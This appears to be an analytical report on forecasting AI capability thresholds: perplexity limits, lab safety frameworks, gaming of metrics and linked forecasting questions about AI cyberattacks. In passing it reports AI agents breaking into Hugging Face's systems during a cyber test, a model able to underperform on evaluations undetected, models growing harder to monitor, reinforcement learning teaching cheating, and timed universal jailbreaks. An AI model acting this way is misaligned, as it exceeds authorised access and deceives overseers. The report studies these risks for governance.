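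According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The threshold was only part of the reason. OpenAI's agents had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform, during a test of their cyber skills. Astra was not involved. Because the pause followed that incident, it isn't clear how much OpenAI would have paused because of the threshold alone.

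OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied Astra's release on September 3, 27 days after the first public warning. OpenAI had treated models as High in cybersecurity since February, so it had about six months between the High and Critical levels to build on existing protections. A government or hospital that waited for the Critical finding had two days to act before the release.

Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. This rule depends less on detecting when a model crosses a threshold, because a company would need the documentation even if its tests had missed a dangerous ability.

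### What governments measure and forecast

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which models need special attention. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. A company can estimate this number before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether the law will apply. But compute is a poor guide to whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and better algorithms make it possible to train more capable models with the same amount of compute.

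OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets these laws, applies mainly to models it has released. It covers internal models only in some cases, and only for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. Internal models could have other dangerous abilities for some time before these legal procedures cover them.

Companies can choose to sign the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must make milestone forecasts. They divide risks into tiers, based largely on what models can do, and estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier they have reached so far. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and can draw on forecasts and surveys made with other companies, but they must explain their assumptions and uncertainties. The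 code also lists trend forecasts of computing power, algorithmic efficiency, data and energy among the information companies can use to assess risk.

This duty makes a company think about the next threshold before reaching it. But each company defines its own tiers, so two companies' dates may refer to different abilities. Companies also don't have to publish their full frameworks, which will make it hard for outsiders to score the forecasts and find out whose are reliable.

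The first *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (December 2025) estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI can complete without help was doubling about every eight months. Models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute also measured safeguards by timing how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets around a model's refusals across many harmful requests. They needed about 10 minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. These trends help officials see what is coming, but no company has to act when a measure reaches a particular value.

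### Perplexity as a shared limit

Under Pachocki's proposal of November 22, companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other trend metrics. They would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough.

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next token. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain as someone guessing a coin toss. The loss figures that OpenAI reports are the natural logarithm of perplexity. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, or perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.5. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, or a perplexity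 of about 2.1.

Those figures partly address Gwern's earlier objection that nobody could tell from a perplexity value what a model would be able to do. OpenAI can now say which abilities appeared at which values, but it learned this afterwards, and nobody knows which abilities will appear at 0.70.

On November 30, Greg Brockman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would need safeguards in place before each step up. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argues that a company holding back alone can lose ground to its competitors. If all of them applied the same rule, each would know what its rivals had to do.

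The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal therefore combines both kinds of measure, with a number at which a company would stop and a milestone it must reach before continuing. Neither is ready to use, because OpenAI did not specify the limit or how to pass the check. Its safety overview also found that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the monitoring ability that the check requires may have been getting worse as models improved.

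In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR staff member who doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for this purpose but thought it was much better than compute. Much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A limit on compute would miss that progress, but a limit on perplexity would catch the part that improves pretraining.

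### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan responded on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and three objections to a limit based on loss. One objection, mentioned earlier, is that such a limit omits reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists the figures behind that objection, including scores on the AECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
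| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 was 12 points more capable. That gap equals almost ten months of progress at the 15 points a year Anthropic averaged before October 2025. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

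Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would lead companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a serious objection because reinforcement learning can teach a model to cheat, so a limit on loss might make models less safe at the same level of ability. OpenAI's plan to use other tests alongside perplexity would reduce the problem only if those tests could also stop a company.

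Loss figures can't be compared between companies, because each company measures loss on its own private code. Code in a repetitive style is easier to predict, so a model with a loss of 0.75 at one company could be weaker than a model with a loss of 0.78 at another. Only the slopes of the loss trends can be compared. A shared test would solve this, but it would have to stay secret, because companies could train on a published one.

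### Which measures are easier to game?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target. Companies normally want a low loss, because it means a better model. Under a limit on loss, they would want the reported loss to stay high, and Kaplan's remaining objection is that they could keep it high by changing how they organize training or format the test. For example, a company might keep some useful data out of pretraining and add it later. The final model would be about as capable, but the reported loss would be higher.

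Even a small change to its reported loss would give a company useful extra time before it reached a limit. OpenAI's loss has recently fallen by 0.156 a year, and at that rate, adding 0.01 to the reported figure would delay reaching a limit by about three weeks. At the older rate of 0.022 a year, the delay would be more than five months.

Companies can weaken a milestone more simply by interpreting it narrowly. OpenAI could have argued that a few targets were not "many", and outsiders would have had little information to judge that claim. The company itself decides whether it has to stop. Outside review helps, and Anthropic's policy requires it when a model crosses the AI research threshold and the public Risk Report leaves out important information. But Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and also decides whether the model has crossed the threshold.

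A model could also distort the results. OpenAI found that Astra could underperform on evaluations without detection when told to do so. The framework suggests using a cautious upper estimate of a model's ability in such cases. Pretraining loss is probably less vulnerable to this, because developers can compute it from the probabilities a model assigns to text before they train the model to pursue goals.

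The Rupture Brief points out that OpenAI's two essays proposed no outside checks, while Kaplan's reply suggested evaluators working inside the companies. Kaplan would also combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Gaming all of them at once would be harder than gaming the loss. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. Anthropic has not set limits on these figures, so for now they make companies more transparent but don't require them to act.

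### Late alarms and false alarms

A limit on a metric can give more warning than a milestone because a company can see the metric approaching the limit. How much more depends on how fast the metric is changing. If the limit were 0.05 below OpenAI's current loss, the company would take over two years to reach it at the older rate but less than four months at the recent one. A regulator who planned around the older rate in January 2026 would have had less time than expected, because the company would have reached the limit that year.

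The right moment to act also depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is already dangerous, *F* the cost of acting when it isn't, and *L* the expected cost of failing to act when it is. Acting is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *L*)

Suppose a needless delay costs $2 billion, and releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 10% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Then *L* is $20 billion, and the company should act once *p* exceeds 9%. OpenAI's announcement that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability fits this reasoning, since OpenAI acted well before it was sure the model had that ability.

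Precautions have drawbacks, though. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and said its security work had caused great cost and delay to research. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also conceded that the limits on Astra would block some legitimate work on finding and fixing security flaws. If attackers have similar tools, restricting access because of a false alarm could leave defenders worse off.

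False alarms do more harm with a general measure because it doesn't show which ability is dangerous. OpenAI's cyber threshold let the company release Astra widely while limiting the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. A perplexity limit would have held back the whole model, including its uses in medicine and teaching. However, a general measure could catch a danger that nobody had thought to set a threshold for.

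## How should forecasting questions be written to combine milestones and trends?

A company's threshold marks the point at which a model could do something dangerous, but a government or a hospital also needs to know how likely someone is to use it that way. Forecasters can connect the threshold to that risk with linked questions about the value a metric will reach, the chance that it will pass the threshold, and the chance of real harm if it does.

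### Choosing what to ask

The best way to write a forecasting question is to start with a decision that somebody has to make. Sempere complains in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* that questions about AI are rarely tied to one. For example, a Metaculus tournament asked how many natural language processing papers researchers would post online by 2030, but few people would act differently if the answer doubled. By contrast, an electricity company deciding whether to replace its old control systems could use a forecast of attacks on power grids.

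The next step is to define the event. Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin knows of at least five definitions of human-level AGI. If the writer leaves such a term vague, forecasters will answer different questions, but making it precise takes a lot of work. Sempere's group defined a "leading lab" as one that has trained a model in the last two years with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to then. Unlike a list of company names, this definition will include newcomers, but it works only if someone keeps a record of the largest runs.

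The event should also be hard to achieve by a fluke. A book published in 1984 was credited to a program called Racter, but the text was mostly nonsense, and readers were interested because a computer had produced it. Requiring success on a large sample of tasks chosen beforehand prevents such flukes.

For the metric, Costa proposes five checks:

- The target, and the population of systems or tasks it covers, are explicit.
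- Enough systems have measurements of both the predictor and the outcome.
- A statistical link connects the different versions of a benchmark.
- The record includes the test's procedure and computing budget.
- The stated uncertainty allows for results that come from the same source.

A forecast of hacking ability based on training compute would fail the second check if companies keep their compute secret. Costa also proposes that forecasters decide how they will test their method on past data before they see how well it does.

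Finally, the questions need to resolve at different times. In *Concrete AI Timelines*, vluzko wants some to resolve in three months and others in ten years, so that forecasters build a track record on the early ones. One of vluzko's questions links a metric to a milestone: how long after AI beats people on a competitive programming benchmark will a company use AI for entry-level coding?

### A linked set for AI cyberattacks

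AIs already score at or near the maximum on several real tests of hacking ability, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose a testing institute publishes NetRange 1.0, a set of 200 simulated company networks. An AI's score is the share of networks it takes over completely.

| | Score | Threshold | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What will be the highest NetRange 1.0 score by June 30, 2027? | Will that score be at least 65%? | Will an attack run mainly by AI cut power to 100,000 people for two hours between July 2027 and June 2028? |
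| Form of answer | Five quantiles | One probability | Two probabilities, one for each answer to the threshold question |
| Tools and budget | Standard hacking software, no human help, $500 of computing per network | Same as for the score | No limits, because attackers choose their own |
| Source | The institute's results page on July 31, 2027 | Same as for the score | Reports from national cyber agencies or major security firms by the end of 2028 |
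| Judge | A named professor of computer security, with a named deputy | Same as for the score | Three named investigators of cyber incidents |
| If the source disappears | The judge runs an archived copy of the test, or voids the question if that is impossible | Same as for the score | The judges use a second list of agencies and firms |
| At saturation | Any score above 95% counts as "over 95%" | No effect, since 65% is well below the ceiling | No ceiling, because one attack settles the question |

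The computing budget matters because AI systems usually get further with a larger one, as Claude Opus 4.6 evidently did in AISI's simulated attack. If the institute releases NetRange 2.0, the old version still settles the question. The judge should not convert scores between versions unless many systems have been tested on both.

Suppose a forecaster gives these quantiles for the score:

| Quantile | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
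|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NetRange 1.0 score | 30% | 40% | 52% | 65% | 78% |

Since 65% is the 75% quantile, the chance of reaching the threshold is 25%. A forecaster who gives these quantiles and then answers 40% to the threshold question has made a mistake somewhere, and the organizers can point it out before the survey closes.

Now suppose the forecaster puts the chance of an attack at 12% if AI passes the threshold and 4% if it doesn't. With a vertical bar meaning "given", the overall chance is

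P(attack) = P(pass) × P(attack | pass) + P(fail) × P(attack | fail)

= 0.25 × 0.12 + 0.75 × 0.04 = 6%

Half of this risk comes from futures in which no AI reaches 65%. Multiplying only the first two numbers would give 3% and leave out that half, an easy mistake for forecasters who focus only on the threshold.

The organizers should also ask directly for the overall chance of an attack. If the forecaster answers 15%, then with the other answers unchanged, the chance of an attack after a pass would have to be 48%. The forecaster put it at 12%, so they have to revise at least one answer.

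If some AI passes the test in a given year, criminals will probably also have better AI of every kind that year. The gap between 12% and 4% therefore reflects more than the danger added by one model, and a regulator who blocked the first model to pass should expect to reduce the risk by less than 8 percentage points.

The conditional probabilities are the hardest part to estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) offers one approach, with nine models of how AI could assist particular kinds of attack. Its estimates come from a Delphi study, in which experts revise their answers after seeing those of others, and from AI systems that simulate experts.

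### A real question about AI-enabled attacks

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) is a useful precedent for wording the attack question. It covered disruption to critical infrastructure in 19 listed countries before July 1, 2026. The final forecast from 67 people was 4%, and the question resolved as no.

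Much of the question's wording was specific. Examples of sufficient disruption included a two-hour outage and losses above $1 million, and the criteria listed who could attribute an attack to a state. But the condition about AI was loose, and AI-written phishing emails or a credible report that called the attack "AI-assisted" could satisfy it. The question could therefore have resolved as yes without any AI taking over a network, which is the ability NetRange measures. The question also excluded attacks by ordinary criminals, who can cut off electricity too. The linked set accepts any attacker but requires investigators to find that AI carried out most of the attack.

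The RAND Forecasting Initiative has since closed, leaving a read-only archive. It could no longer resolve a question due in 2028, so the question writer should name someone outside the platform who will publish the answer.

### Finding a wrong link

Once the score is known, it tests the trend forecast separately from the rest. Whatever happens with attacks, a score of 85% would be above the forecaster's 90% quantile and suggest that the forecaster underestimated how fast progress would be.

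The link from the threshold to an attack is much harder to test. Suppose AI passes and a year goes by without an attack. The forecaster gave a 12% chance of an attack if AI passed, which made this outcome 88% likely. A 2% forecast would have made it 98% likely, so the outcome only slightly favors the lower number. Nobody can score the forecaster's 4% chance of an attack if AI failed, because AI passed.

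More common events give faster feedback. Suppose the forecaster expects ten confirmed cases in that year of AI taking over a real company's network, and a skeptic who thinks NetRange is unrealistic expects two. If cases occur independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution:

P(*k* cases) = *e*^(−*λ*) *λ*^*k* / *k*!

Here *λ* is the expected number of cases. The chance of two cases or fewer is 0.3% if the forecaster is right and 68% if the skeptic is right. Two cases would be strong evidence that NetRange scores don't carry over to real networks. The evidence would be somewhat weaker in practice, because investigators miss some cases and one gang might attack several companies with the same tool.

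A low count could also mean that the warning worked. Sempere points out that a forecast of high risk can lead people to reduce the risk, which makes the forecast look wrong. Asking what the risk would be if nobody acted doesn't solve this, since the question can't resolve once somebody has acted. Counting blocked attempts as well would help explain a low count. Many blocked attempts would mean the AI was capable and the defenses were good, while few would suggest the AI was weak or attackers weren't using it.

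### How the Forecasting Research Institute words its questions

The institute's expert panel, LEAP, gets five or six questions a month. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, panelists answer some with a probability, some with the 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles of a quantity, and some with a single number. They see the background, past data and resolution criteria before they answer, and the most accurate can win prizes. The institute also corrects impossible answers. For example, it raised forecasts of the best FrontierMath score to 19% if they were lower, because the record was already 19%.

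The past data shown with a question can mislead forecasters. For a question about the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI, panelists saw a starting value of 2%. A later draft of the source gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 18%, which is nine times the first figure but only about four times the second.

That question allows experts appointed by the institute to choose a similar study if the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis doesn't repeat its own. For questions that no outside data can settle, panelists estimate the true value on the resolution date. The institute is also studying ways to score people by comparing their answers with those of other panelists.

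Some milestones depend on a panel's opinion from the start. In its 2026 survey on AI timelines, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. To qualify as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost at most five times as much as the human labor.

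Panelists first gave the chance that AGI would arrive this century, then a date assuming that it would. The experts' medians were 80% and 2050. Combining them gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because only half of the 80% falls before the median date. Quoting 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't arrive this century.

In another question about the panel's future opinion, panelists predicted what share of them would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI at the end of 2030. The average answer was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the text after criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two statements are very different, because every panelist could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being certain that most would choose a different description.

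Even careful vetting doesn't catch everything. The institute dropped a question about AI tutoring in schools because panelists had read it in opposite ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines harms by numbers where it can. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. The institute's biosecurity study is closer to a linked set of questions. Its participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 three times: without conditions, if AI enabled 10% of non-experts to synthesize influenza, and if it enabled 50% to do so. Asking about two levels instead of one shows how steeply participants think the risk rises as more non-experts gain this ability.

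### Counting milestones from a fixed list

A count of milestones behaves like a trend metric, even though each milestone either happens or doesn't. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts solutions to the most-discussed open problems in mathematics. The count was made after AI, or people with heavy AI help, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months. It measures progress on problems that mathematicians cared about before AI could solve them, which a benchmark written for AI measures less directly.

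djbinder counted after the results were in. To forecast such a count, people have to fix the list first, because a solved problem attracts attention and might then rank higher. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) shows how to do this. AI models rank the problems by importance, each edition keeps its ranks, and resolved problems stay on the list. But only 148 of the 500 entries in the October 2026 edition had a separately dated note on their status. Someone still has to check that every problem on the list is open when forecasting begins.

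When a forecasting question counts milestones from a list, the rules for counting matter as much as the list. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% were full solutions, 27% solved special cases, and 42% came with a complete computer-checked proof. The count is about 156 if it includes only results with checked proofs, 234 if it includes all full solutions, and 335 if it also includes special cases. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs. A computer check verifies only a proof of the formal version of a problem, and when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal versions matched the originals.

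A list about AI's abilities must also separate AI's work from people's. Epoch AI's *Open Problems* (2026) counts a problem as solved by AI only if AI unambiguously contributed the core ideas. In one case, an author thought it would be practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, so Epoch AI didn't count that problem. This rule makes it unlikely that AI will get credit for people's work, but if applied to biological weapons, for example, it would miss some dangerous collaborations between people and AI.

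Counts are also less predictable than they look. Suppose a list has 100 open problems, and each has a 25% chance of being solved next year. The expected count is 25, and its standard deviation is

√(*n* *p* (1 − *p*) (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*))

where *n* is 100, *p* is 0.25 and *r* is the correlation between any two problems. With no correlation this is about 4 problems. With a correlation of 0.2 it is about 20, because one better AI system could solve many of them at once.

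### Richard Ngo's scale of human time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replaces the single milestone of AGI with a series of milestones. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t*. A one-minute AGI can answer questions about a short text, a one-hour AGI can write a short article, and a one-month AGI can found a startup or make a scientific discovery. The longest *t* that AI has reached so far is a trend metric. Ngo extends the scale to groups and thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

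Ngo's scale covers nearly all mental work and compares AI with experts, whereas METR's time horizon comes mainly from software tasks. Ngo's scale is closer to what people mean by AGI but much harder to measure. A question writer who used it would have to choose a sample of tasks from many professions, recruit experts, and decide how to compare results that are hard to judge, such as two startups.

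The steps are also unevenly spaced. If *t* doubled every 4.3 months, going from a minute to an hour would take 25 months, from an hour to an eight-hour day 13 months, and from a day to a 167-hour working month 19 months. A forecaster who only counted steps could mistake the increase from 13 to 19 months for a slowdown.

### What linked questions cost

Linked questions take up a lot of forecasters' time. The median LEAP expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or about eight minutes per question. If the cyberattack set includes the overall chance of an attack and the expected counts of successful and blocked attempts, it needs six answers plus the quantiles, which would fill a monthly survey. The institute pays experts about $167 per survey, or about $50,000 for 300 people. Sempere adds that a bundle of similar questions can be dull to answer.

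The organizers could give each forecaster only some of the questions, but then fewer people would answer each one. If 60 people's errors were independent, splitting them into six groups of ten would make the error of each group's average about 2.4 times as large as that of the full group's average. But forecasters often make the same errors about AI. If half the variance in their errors came from a shared mistake, such as expecting slow progress, the error of each group's average would be only about 4% larger. Splitting the group would then reduce accuracy only slightly, though adding forecasters would also do little to improve it.

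When the same mistake affects several linked estimates, the errors multiply. Suppose forecasters estimate a 25% chance of passing the threshold and a 12% chance of an attack after a pass, but the true chances are 50% and 24%. Each estimate is too low by a factor of two, but their product is 3% instead of 12%, which is too low by a factor of four. Because the arithmetic looks careful, people may trust the result more than a direct guess that would have been no less accurate.

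AI forecasters could reduce the work of forecasting large sets of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) has several AI models estimate catastrophic risks every week, including how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The institute reports that the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy on its forecasting benchmark. However, models trained on similar text may make similar mistakes, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent experts. It would be sensible to have AI update the score forecasts weekly and save the experts' time for the conditional questions, which have the least data to extrapolate from.
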